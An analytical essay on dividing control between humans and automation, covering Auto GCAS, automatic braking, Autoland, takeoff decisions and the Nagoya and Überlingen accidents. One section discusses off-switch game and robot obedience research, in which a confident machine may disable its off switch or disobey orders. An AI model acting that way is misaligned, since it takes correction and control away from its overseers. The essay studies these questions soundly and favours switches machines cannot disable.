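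The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both totals are undated but must be later than May 2020, when the company's count, as reproduced by Defence Blog, was nine aircraft and ten pilots. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16, but gives no newer total.

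Calling an event a "save" always involves a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is fairly reliable here, because the system acts so late that few pilots who had done nothing by then would have recovered unaided. The bigger weakness is that the totals include only successes. A full assessment would also need the number of needless pull-ups and of crashes in aircraft that carried the system.

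Air Combat Command reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate would very probably be below about one in 550. But test crews plan their dives, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system performs in unplanned emergencies, and it is no evidence of how often the system activates without need. The laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind is a forecast, and a dozen saves do not confirm or refute it.

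### Braking for a driver

Automatic emergency braking follows the same sequence in a car. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, imagines a man driving fast on a dark night when the car warns of an obstacle ahead. He can't see one and wonders whether the alarm is false. If he slows down, the computer doesn't need to intervene. If he doesn't respond, it may have to apply the brakes.

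Unlike an airline pilot after a terrain caution, this driver has no time to check whether the machine is right, and the sensors may detect something he can't see. If the car had to wait for his agreement, it would probably brake too late. But he is awake and may have a reason for not braking, so his inaction is weaker evidence than a fighter pilot's that the machine should act.

The latest safe moment is also harder to define on the road, because a driver can swerve as well as brake. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. To stop in time, it must start braking 25 metres away, 1.25 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. If the driver can instead avoid the obstacle by swerving two metres, with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, they can wait until about 0.9 seconds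 before the car would hit it.

A system that brakes 1.25 seconds before a predicted collision will sometimes interrupt a driver who was about to steer round the obstacle. Waiting until swerving is no longer possible avoids this, but the car will then hit the obstacle at a little over half its original speed. The conflict worsens with speed, because braking takes longer while swerving takes about the same time. An unnecessary stop can also endanger the driver behind.

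Drivers may also come to rely on the machine. Inagaki describes an experiment with 20 students using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. The cruise control could brake only gently, so an alert told the driver to take over when the car ahead braked hard. The alert sounded correctly in seven trials, then failed to sound in the next. The students responded significantly later than before because they had started waiting for it. The experiment did not test automatic braking, but drivers who expect the car to stop itself have at least as much reason to wait.

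A machine can also respond to inactivity by giving the person more to do. Inagaki considers a lane-keeping system that measures the force on the steering wheel and detects that the driver has hardly been steering. The computer could hand the steering back to try to restore the driver's attention, which might work if the driver is bored but not if the driver has fallen asleep.

### The landing in Colorado

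Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over for much longer than a few seconds. It can fly a light aircraft to an airport and land it if the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can activate itself. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes Garmin's confirmation that the landing was successful.

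The twin-engined Beechcraft King Air left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers and lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the first reports said one was. Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), citing the aircraft's operator, reports that the crew put on oxygen masks and that an emergency descent mode came on automatically. The pilots then let Autoland continue. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* also describes leaving it engaged as their decision.

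The flight is therefore good evidence that Autoland can complete a landing in service, but it doesn't show the system rescuing a crew who couldn't fly. The pilots apparently kept final authority and used it by choosing not to intervene. Few people on the ground could have known this, because a crew that has chosen to let the machine fly can look much like one that has passed out. The FAA's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), said that a pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and an emergency system had activated, which could fit either case.

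Autoland also can't wait, as Auto GCAS does, until a pilot's inaction has only a few plausible explanations. A landing takes minutes, so the machine has to take over while the pilots may still be able to fly. Their ability to take the aircraft back therefore matters more than it does in a fighter.

### Approval given in advance

Inagaki accepts that a machine may act without an instruction in order to keep people safe, provided that the operator "approved beforehand such automatic life-saving actions in emergency". This suggests that Auto GCAS does not violate human authority, because it is carrying out the pilot's standing directive to pull up if the pilot fails to. Supervisory control already works this way, since an autopilot makes thousands of corrections that nobody orders individually.

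The reply assumes that the person whose command the machine replaces also gave the approval, but often somebody else did. The Air Force decided to install Auto GCAS, and its pilots fly the aircraft they are assigned. King Air Magazine reports that Blackhawk Aerospace added Autoland to the 1984 King Air in February 2025. An aircraft's owner decides whether to buy such equipment, and the pilots may have had no say. A driver may have borrowed the car, and the people in the car behind did not agree to its automatic braking. Pilots can at least learn the rules and refuse to fly, although they may lose their jobs for refusing. A borrower may not know that the car can brake by itself.

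It also matters what the person approved. Nearly everyone would agree to a pull-up that saves their life, but a real system will occasionally pull up because of a bad map or a faulty sensor. LeClair and colleagues expect regulators to accept a small risk that the machine will cause a collision, because it should prevent many more. That trade-off is reasonable, but a pilot has agreed to it only if he or she knows about the risk. Sullenberger had never learned that his A320 could weaken his commands, so his decision to fly it was hardly informed consent to that feature. Upgrades raise the same problem, because a pilot who accepted a system's original rules has not necessarily accepted later changes to them.

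Consent that a person can't withdraw resembles the order Ulysses gave his crew, to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said when he heard the Sirens. Consent to Auto GCAS and Autoland can be withdrawn, because a conscious pilot can override them. In a fighter, though, Auto GCAS intervenes late so that the pilot can fly freely until then, which leaves almost no time to refuse. A pilot who thinks the terrain map is wrong has perhaps a second or two to decide and override the system, and will probably die if the map was right. The realistic options are often to stop the pull-up after it has begun, or to switch the system off before the flight and lose its protection.

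The objection from authority has little force when the pilot is unconscious, because nobody is giving a conflicting command and the pilot has every reason to want the machine to act. Prior approval makes the action easier to justify, but even without approval it would be hard to object, just as few people would blame a passenger for taking the controls.

The hardest cases involve a pilot who is awake but impaired. Loss of cabin pressure can starve the brain of oxygen, and people in that state often feel well. A confused pilot might switch Autoland off when it is most needed, and a system that always disconnects on command would allow this. A system that could override the switch would save some of those pilots, but it would also keep control of the aircraft when an alert pilot had correctly recognised a fault. The pilot's earlier approval doesn't settle who should have final authority, because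 it covered both the automatic landing and the switch that stops it.

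## Calculating who should decide

Whether a confused pilot should be able to switch off an automatic landing depends partly on how often pilots in that position are wrong and how often the machine is. Inagaki holds that designers can't settle such questions by argument alone and need experiments, simulations and mathematical models. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) presents a model for cars that compares support by warning, in which the machine tells the driver what to do, with support by action, in which the machine does it.

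### A driver who has not braked

Suppose the car ahead slows sharply and the driver behind does nothing. If the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. It helps only if it detects no braking.

The model writes U for traffic that really is unsafe and S for safe, and A for a driver who really is acting and NA for one who isn't. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognises unsafe traffic, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises a driver's failure to act. When the traffic is unsafe and the driver is not braking, the chances of preventing an accident are

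*by action: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)*

*by warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)*

where IA means that the driver initiates the needed action after the warning. That last factor can't exceed 1, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does.

The paper gives no numbers, so these are only illustrative. If the computer recognises unsafe traffic 95 percent of the time and a driver's inaction 99 percent of the time, automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or 94 percent, of the accidents. If drivers respond to 70 percent of warnings, warnings prevent 66 percent.

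The computer can also intervene when it shouldn't. If the driver is already braking and the computer misses it, which happens with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A), the driver gets a redundant warning or slightly stronger braking than expected. This should be rare, because a car's electronics can easily detect a pressed brake pedal. A false alarm in safe traffic is more serious. Its probability is

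*P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)*

for both kinds of support. A needless warning is a nuisance and may teach the driver to distrust the system, but needless emergency braking may cause a crash from behind. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the result is just under 1 percent of safe occasions.

Inagaki and Sheridan stop there, without asking how common safe and unsafe occasions are or what each mistake costs. Both matter a great deal. Let p be the share of occasions on which the traffic is unsafe and the driver isn't braking, and q the share on which the traffic is safe and the driver isn't braking. Let L be the cost of an accident, and C the extra cost of a needless braking compared with a needless warning. Automatic braking is then better than a warning if

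*p × P("U"|U) × [1 − P(IA|warning)] × L > q × P("U"|S) × C*

The factor P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels. With the illustrative numbers, the table shows how many times the car brakes needlessly for each accident that a warning would not have prevented.

| Safe occasions for each dangerous one | Needless brakings, false-alarm rate 0.01 | Needless brakings, false-alarm rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
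| 100 | 3.5 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 351 | 3.5 |

In the bottom row, a system with the higher false-alarm rate is worth having only if an accident costs more than 351 times C. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 percent lowers that figure only to 337, while cutting false alarms tenfold lowers it to 35. A designer who wants to justify automatic braking should therefore usually work on false alarms first.

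Two further effects favour action more than the formulas suggest. First, the computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, and a system that brakes can wait longer than one that must give the driver time to react. Second, the 70 percent response rate is unlikely to last. At the higher false-alarm rate in the bottom row, only about one warning in a hundred would be genuine, and many drivers would learn to ignore the warnings.

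### A driver about to change lanes

In the second case, a driver is about to do something dangerous. The driver glances at the side mirror more often, which suggests an intention to change lanes, while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer first infers what the driver intends and then checks the traffic.

The computer can warn the driver, use soft protection by making the steering wheel stiffer, or use hard protection by ignoring the driver's steering for a while. The chances of preventing a collision are

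*hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)*

*soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)*

*warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)*

where A now means that the driver is about to change lanes, and BO that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. Hard protection prevents the most collisions because it doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation.

If the lane is clear, all three interfere wrongly with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but with different results. The warning annoys the driver, soft protection requires a harder push, and hard protection prevents a proper lane change, which Inagaki and Sheridan count as a lost opportunity. Preventing the lane change could be much worse if the driver was steering round an obstacle. They also doubt that designers can easily reduce these errors, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and drivers disagree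 about how big a gap is safe.

The computer may also wrongly predict that a driver is about to change lanes. An unnecessary warning is annoying, but the driver may never notice silent protection, because drivers can feel it only when they turn the wheel.

To choose between hard and soft protection, a designer also needs to know how often drivers push through when the machine is wrong, which the model doesn't include. Soft protection works very well if drivers push through mostly in those cases. If they push through just as often when a car really is coming, their overrides correct some of the machine's errors but also allow some collisions.

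### What drivers accepted

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared warnings, automatic action and no support for drivers in a moving-base simulator. Both kinds of support helped prevent accidents. Drivers accepted help that the machine started by itself as long as the help could not surprise them, but their acceptance varied with the situation.

Inagaki and Sheridan report that when drivers disregarded warnings, the warnings were less effective than automatic action by the machine. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

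That explanation is plausible, but the reason for the machine's action is also easier to see in the braking case, because a driver can see the car ahead slowing, while the car behind may be hidden. A fairer test would give drivers equally good evidence of the danger in both situations. Drivers were reluctant to accept the simulated computer even though it made no mistakes about the traffic or the driver, and they would probably like hard protection less after it had wrongly blocked them a few times.

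Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a compromise, since the driver can take authority back. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared soft protection with warnings in a second simulator experiment. Both were effective, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe. Soft protection lets drivers override the machine when they know better, but drivers who reasoned wrongly under uncertainty could undo some of its benefit.

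### Engine failure on the runway

During an aircraft's takeoff, who should hold authority changes predictably as speed increases, whereas a driver can need help at any moment. If an engine fails on the runway, the pilot must either stop or take off and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. Crews calculate V1 for each takeoff from the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other conditions.

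The FAA defines V1 as the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as braking, so the pilot has to decide before reaching it. OPSGROUP, an information-sharing group for aircraft operators, points out that the term "decision speed," which pilots often use for V1, is misleading.

The rule is simple, but according to Inagaki, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like a failed engine, so the pilot may not know which has happened.

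At high speed, even a short hesitation adds a lot to the distance an aircraft needs to stop. Suppose an aircraft is moving at 72 metres per second (140 knots), is still gaining 1 metre per second every second on its remaining engine, and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds before braking, the aircraft stops about 195 metres further down the runway. These numbers are illustrative, but an extra 195 metres could easily take an aircraft off the end of the runway.

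Inagaki compared the expected loss under different allocations of authority, given that an alert has sounded. The model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misunderstand or can't decide, and for costs that depend on the situation. It gives three results:

- Well below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot may hesitate because he or she can't tell whether the engine has failed.
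- Between these speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

A pilot may know something the sensor doesn't detect, such as that a bang came from a tyre. At low speed there is time to use that knowledge, and a slightly late stop does little harm. Close to V1 there is almost no time to use it, and delay can cause an accident whether the pilot stops or continues the takeoff. The computer should have authority at that point if its errors would do less harm than the pilot's errors and delays combined, even if the pilot has better judgment.

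In an earlier paper on the same model, Inagaki concluded that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. He calls this situation-adaptive autonomy, in which final authority passes between human and machine as circumstances change. Auto GCAS is another of his examples.

Inagaki's model implies that pilots could hold authority throughout only if the display directly showed "Go" or "Abort". With the message "Engine failure", the pilot has to work out the response under pressure, because the right action is to stop before V1 and continue after it. Inagaki tested the idea with Takae and Moray in 1999. Decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority shifted between human and computer.

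Real takeoffs confirm that the decision is hard, but not that a computer would make it better. In 2020, a Boeing 737 captain at East Midlands airport took control from the first officer and rejected a takeoff above V1 because of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. According to a safety note from Air Pilots, a British professional body, the company's procedures explicitly ruled out windshear as a reason to stop, even below V1. Code7700 (2019), an aviation training site, reports that many major airlines let only the captain reject a takeoff, so a first officer who notices a problem can only announce it. The site warns that such arrangements can add seconds of delay. Any transfer of authority to a computer near V1 would have to be faster than that and make clear to both pilots who was deciding.

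Shifting authority may also reduce trust. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people trusted such automation less after it made a mistake, and also after they disagreed with it when it was right. When the automation acted without letting people intervene, they kept trusting it if it was perfectly reliable but tended to trust it less if it was only highly reliable. Real machines are never perfectly reliable, so a designer who relies on the takeoff calculation should expect some pilots to distrust the system even when the calculation is correct.

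### What the calculations assume

The driving model assumes that the computer's errors about the traffic are independent of its errors about the driver. This assumption hardly matters for preventing accidents. If the two detection rates are 95 and 99 percent, the computer gets both judgements right between 94 and 95 percent of the time, however the errors are related.

Whether errors are independent matters much more when a false intervention requires two at once. Suppose the computer wrongly detects an intention to change lanes 5 percent of the time and wrongly judges a clear lane unsafe 1 percent of the time. Independent errors would coincide in 0.05 percent of cases, which Inagaki and Sheridan would reasonably call negligible. If one faulty component causes both, they could coincide in up to 1 percent of cases, twenty times as often.

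The human's errors and the machine's may also have a common cause. Fog makes drivers more likely to miss a stopped car, and it can keep a camera from detecting the car too. The computer may then be least likely to detect the danger when the driver fails to brake, in which case its average detection rate overstates how much it helps. Similarly, the Patriot crew's approval added little because it relied on the computer's classification.

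Designers also rarely know the probabilities well. Distraction, for example, is harder to detect than a pressed pedal. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes an attempt to detect it from eye movements while people drove a simulator and did mental arithmetic. For four participants, the method caught between 59 and 88 percent of the distracted periods, with false-alarm rates between about 5 and 17 percent. It also had to treat drivers differently, because distraction produced more short glances in some and fewer in others. A system with error rates like these would be a poor basis for taking authority away from a driver.

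Finally, the calculation can't select a level of automation until somebody decides how much speed matters compared with the operator's workload. Inagaki reports a simulation in which he and two colleagues compared levels of automation for handling a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The procedure was finished soonest at level 6, which leaves the operator a veto, but the operator's mental load was lowest at level 7, which doesn't.

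### A machine unsure of the goal

In Inagaki's models, the human and the machine share the goal of avoiding an accident, and the machine has no uncertainty about that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that is meant to serve a person, but is uncertain what the person wants, would have an incentive to let the person switch it off.

The machine has a possible action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. It can take the action at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the person to allow it or press the switch. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

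*Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)*

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible.

A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That replacement never makes an outcome worse than acting or switching off would have been, so

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

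The machine never loses by waiting for the person's decision, and it gains whenever its own estimates allow that the action could be either good or bad. It needs no special instruction to obey, because the person's decision provides useful information about whether the action is good.

Human error changes this. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −30 if not, and that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case.

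| Machine's estimate that the action is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Machine prefers to wait if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 − 14e | 43% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 − 10.2e | 3% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

An uncertain machine has reason to defer even to a supervisor who is wrong two times in five, but as it nears certainty it will defer only to a nearly perfect one. This is dangerous if the certainty is misplaced. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20 percent and the supervisor errs 10 percent of the time. Waiting for the supervisor would be worth 6.6 and acting only 2, but a machine that estimates the chance of harm at 1 percent will act.

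Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a machine whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

*Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)*

Here π′(U) is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and a correction is a choice against the machine's best guess. Waiting is worth more if the machine is uncertain and the person's choices depend on what is actually good, and less if the machine's best guess is strong and the person often contradicts it. If the person presses the switch at random, waiting is never better than the best alternative.

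Their example of a poor supervisor is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have an off switch. A pilot starved of oxygen may be in a similar position. But the model assumes the supervisor's error rate is known, and an automatic landing system doesn't have that figure for the person trying to switch it off. If it overestimates the pilot's confusion, it will keep control from someone who has correctly noticed a fault.

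Designers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine that underrates what it knows is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about U. The researchers acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

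Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors, and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine learns from what the person communicates about their preferences. It still never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is not, the machine must be uncertain to have any reason to leave the switch alone, and even uncertainty isn't always enough.

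The human's authority in these models is weaker than Billings wanted for pilots. The person can stop the machine only because the machine has calculated that leaving the switch alone is worthwhile, and with a different estimate it would disable the switch. An ordinary autopilot can't disable its own disconnect button, so the pilot's authority doesn't depend on what the autopilot calculates. Engineers have good reason to build a switch the machine can't disable where they can, whatever the machine's incentives.

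### Orders as evidence of what people want

A machine that can't disable its off switch may still have to decide whether to follow an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot treats each order as evidence of the person's preferences and picks the action that best fits its estimate of them.

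They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the "autonomy advantage" as

*Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]*

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The best possible robot can't do worse on average, because it can always take the ordered action and departs from it only when it expects a better result. If the person is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, it eventually learns to follow only the correct orders.

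This is a serious argument against simple obedience. The autopilot at Strasbourg carried out the descent the crew had entered, whereas a machine that inferred their intention might have flagged it. But the guarantee holds only if the robot's model of the person is correct, and Milli and colleagues think a model of something as complicated as human preferences almost certainly won't be.

Suppose a car chooses routes by time and fuel, but its owner also cares about avoiding motorways. If the owner orders it to take a slow road, the car will treat the order as a mistake, because no preference about time and fuel could justify it. In the researchers' simulations, robots that left out some of what the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary at first, but still did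 better than if they had always obeyed. If designers have to err, they should therefore make the robot consider too many factors rather than too few.

A robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates a person's preferences. The theoretically best robot starts with assumptions about what people want and needs to know how error-prone this person is. A simpler robot looks only for the preferences that best explain the person's orders. It obeys the first order if any preferences it can represent would justify that order. A wrong estimate of the person's error rate doesn't change its choices, provided that the person makes errors less often the more serious they are. Milli and colleagues admit that people's errors don't follow such a regular pattern.

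They use the simpler robot's initial obedience as a test. The robot follows the first ten orders even when its model favors a different action, and checks how many the model could have explained if each had been the first. Unless the model could explain nearly all of them, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not worsen long-run results when the model was complete. But every simulated order reflected all of the person's preferences. A real person may give ten orders unrelated to the concern behind the eleventh, and the robot would then pass the test and wrongly disobey the eleventh.

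## When human and machine command opposite actions

A pilot and an automatic system can move control surfaces on an aircraft's tail in opposite directions at the same time, whereas when a robot disobeys an order, only one of the two commands takes effect. A crew can also receive opposite orders from a machine and an air traffic controller, with half a minute to choose between them. Conflicts like these killed 264 people at Nagoya in 1994, 71 over Überlingen in 2002 and 346 in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, although the pilots had the authority to overrule the machine in every case.

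### Why both sides push harder

An autopilot holding a climb counteracts a pilot's push on the controls as it would a gust of wind. The pilot, who wants to descend, finds the aircraft sluggish and pushes harder. Inagaki calls this a conflict of intention. The autopilot has only its last directive to follow, so it can't detect that the pilot has changed the plan.

A simple model shows why the conflict can stay hidden. Suppose the aircraft's rate of climb, y, is the sum of a human input h and a machine input m, and that each side adjusts its input in proportion to its own error:

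*rate of change of h = k × (human's target − y)*

*rate of change of m = k × (machine's target − y)*

The aircraft settles halfway between the two targets. Neither the human nor the machine has reached its target, so h and m keep growing in opposite directions while y hardly moves. Someone watching only the flight path sees little change until one input reaches its limit. The other side then abruptly takes control, with a large input already applied.

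Holding a machine back by force is different from taking control of it. In September 1993, as an Air France Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti, its automatic system began a go-around, abandoning the landing to climb away. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and landed anyway. One lever slipped from his grip and moved to full forward thrust, and the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. Four people had minor injuries.

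### Nagoya, 1994

An airliner's tail has a large horizontal surface, the stabilizer, with smaller hinged elevators along its rear edge. The control column moves the elevators. The stabilizer moves more slowly and is adjusted to carry the steady load, which pilots call trimming. On the Airbus A300-600R, the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a stabilizer at full travel can overpower the elevators.

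On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600R was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. The account below comes from the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggers the go-around lever, and thrust rises |
| 13 | Someone engages both autopilots, which adopt go-around mode |
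| About 31 | The stabilizer is close to its nose-up limit |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots at about 700 feet |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection applies full thrust |
| 58 | The captain takes the controls |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies full thrust |
| 86 | The aircraft peaks at about 1,730 feet, already stalled |
| 100 | Impact |

The go-around lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot triggers it with the same finger movement used to grip the knob. The captain noticed the mistake within seconds and told the first officer to disengage it. He later pointed out twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode and told the first officer to push the nose down.

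The first officer pushed the control column forward, which moved the elevators nose-down. The autopilots moved the stabilizer nose-up in response, from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees. For a while the two cancelled out, much as in the model, and the aircraft flew level and then descended. The first officer also pressed the trim switch three times to relieve the force on the column, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is engaged.

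Disconnecting the autopilots left the stabilizer where it was. "I still cannot push it down," the first officer told the captain. The low speed and high nose then triggered the stall protection, which added thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, this raised the nose further. When the captain took over, he pushed the column to its limit and was puzzled that the nose kept rising. His own go-around added more thrust. The nose reached 52 degrees above the horizon before the aircraft fell.

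To take back authority, the crew had to stop the machine and trim the stabilizer back to normal. They could stop the machine with the disconnect button or by leaving go-around mode, which required selecting both a new vertical mode and a new lateral one. Pressing the button for landing mode, which the investigators think the crew tried, had no effect. The crew eventually stopped the machine but apparently never realized that they also had to retrim the stabilizer. The captain used the trim switch only intermittently.

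Several design choices made this hard to work out. A force of 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing or go-around mode. In those modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer. The aircraft also let pilots help the autopilot by adding force while it was lining up with the approach path, so the same push could assist the autopilot in one phase of flight and oppose it in another. The manual warned against overriding the autopilot but described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought pilots could read this as both a recommendation and a prohibition.

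The original design had an alarm for stabilizer movement. British regulators complained that it sounded too often during automatic landings, so Airbus disabled it whenever an autopilot was in command. That left a position indicator and a turning wheel beside the pilots' seats, outside their normal view in a dark cockpit.

Airbus had already seen three conflicts between pilot and autopilot over the stabilizer, in 1985, at Helsinki in 1989 and at Moscow in 1991, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*. At Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots, then repeatedly stalled and climbed again before the crew recovered, partly because someone unintentionally trimmed the nose down. In June 1993, Airbus offered a recommended modification that would make the autopilot disconnect under a 15-kilogram force in go-around mode too, above 400 feet. China Airlines decided to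 install it when a flight control computer next needed repair, and none did before the accident. The Japanese investigators believed the modification would have prevented the abnormal trim.

The investigators listed the lever's design, the missing warning, the unclear manual and the failure to make the modification mandatory among the causes, so the FAA understates the investigation's scope when it describes it as focusing primarily on crew error.

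### After Nagoya

French and American regulators made the modification compulsory within months. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission pointed out that below 400 feet, a pilot could still push against a modified autopilot and drive the stabilizer the wrong way. The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and wanted an alert whenever the stabilizer moved, whatever had commanded it.

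More general rules came twelve years later. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) covered new designs and significant changes to existing ones, and AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) linked the rule to two of the NTSB's recommendations. Under the regulation, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. The regulation also requires a visual and audible warning after the autopilot disengages.

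The warning matters because an autopilot that yields easily can also yield by accident. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew busy with a faulty indicator light flew into the Everglades after someone had apparently nudged the control column and released the autopilot's altitude hold. *SE032* tries to address both dangers by recommending that autopilots yield to significant manual force, but that their internal monitoring not disconnect them while they are properly correcting a deviation.

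### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

At Nagoya, the pilot and the autopilot were moving control surfaces on the aircraft's tail in opposition to each other. TCAS, the collision avoidance system, only advises crews, but its advice to one crew relies on an assumption about what another crew will do.

TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft are closest, which for a head-on approach is roughly distance divided by closing speed. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives two thresholds for aircraft above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds, the crew gets a traffic advisory and should look for the other aircraft without manoeuvring. At 35 seconds, they get a resolution advisory, such as "climb", and should quickly reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

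Each unit works out whether climbing or descending would give more vertical separation, then radios its choice to the other aircraft so that the other unit selects the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes determines which unit changes its choice. The units keep checking afterwards and can strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse it.

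Suppose both aircraft start at the same height and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds. If both crews comply, they end up 1,500 feet apart. If one complies and the other stays level, they end up 750 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory, they end up at the same height. A pilot who doubts an advisory therefore does far less harm by ignoring it than by doing the opposite.

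### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while following an unexpected arrival at another airport on a second screen. Maintenance had disabled the telephones and the visual part of his conflict alert system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict but couldn't reach him.

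Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly, and its pilot in command ordered a descent. TCAS then commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, 36 seconds before the collision.

The Tupolev's copilot objected that TCAS was commanding a climb, but he was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could learn of an advisory only if a crew told him, repeated his instruction to descend. He also said the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was coming from the left.

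*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's BFU, shows that the 757's crew disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after their TCAS advisory and descended as instructed. TCAS then issued an advisory to descend faster, which they followed. Thirteen seconds before impact they reported a TCAS descent, but the controller was busy at the other screen. The Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb faster eight seconds before impact. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

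Both TCAS units had strengthened their original advisories, and neither had reversed. As at Nagoya, the automation responded to a crew's opposing action with a stronger command in the same direction. A later version, TCAS 7.1, is better at recognizing that an aircraft isn't following its advisory and reversing the advisories to both aircraft.

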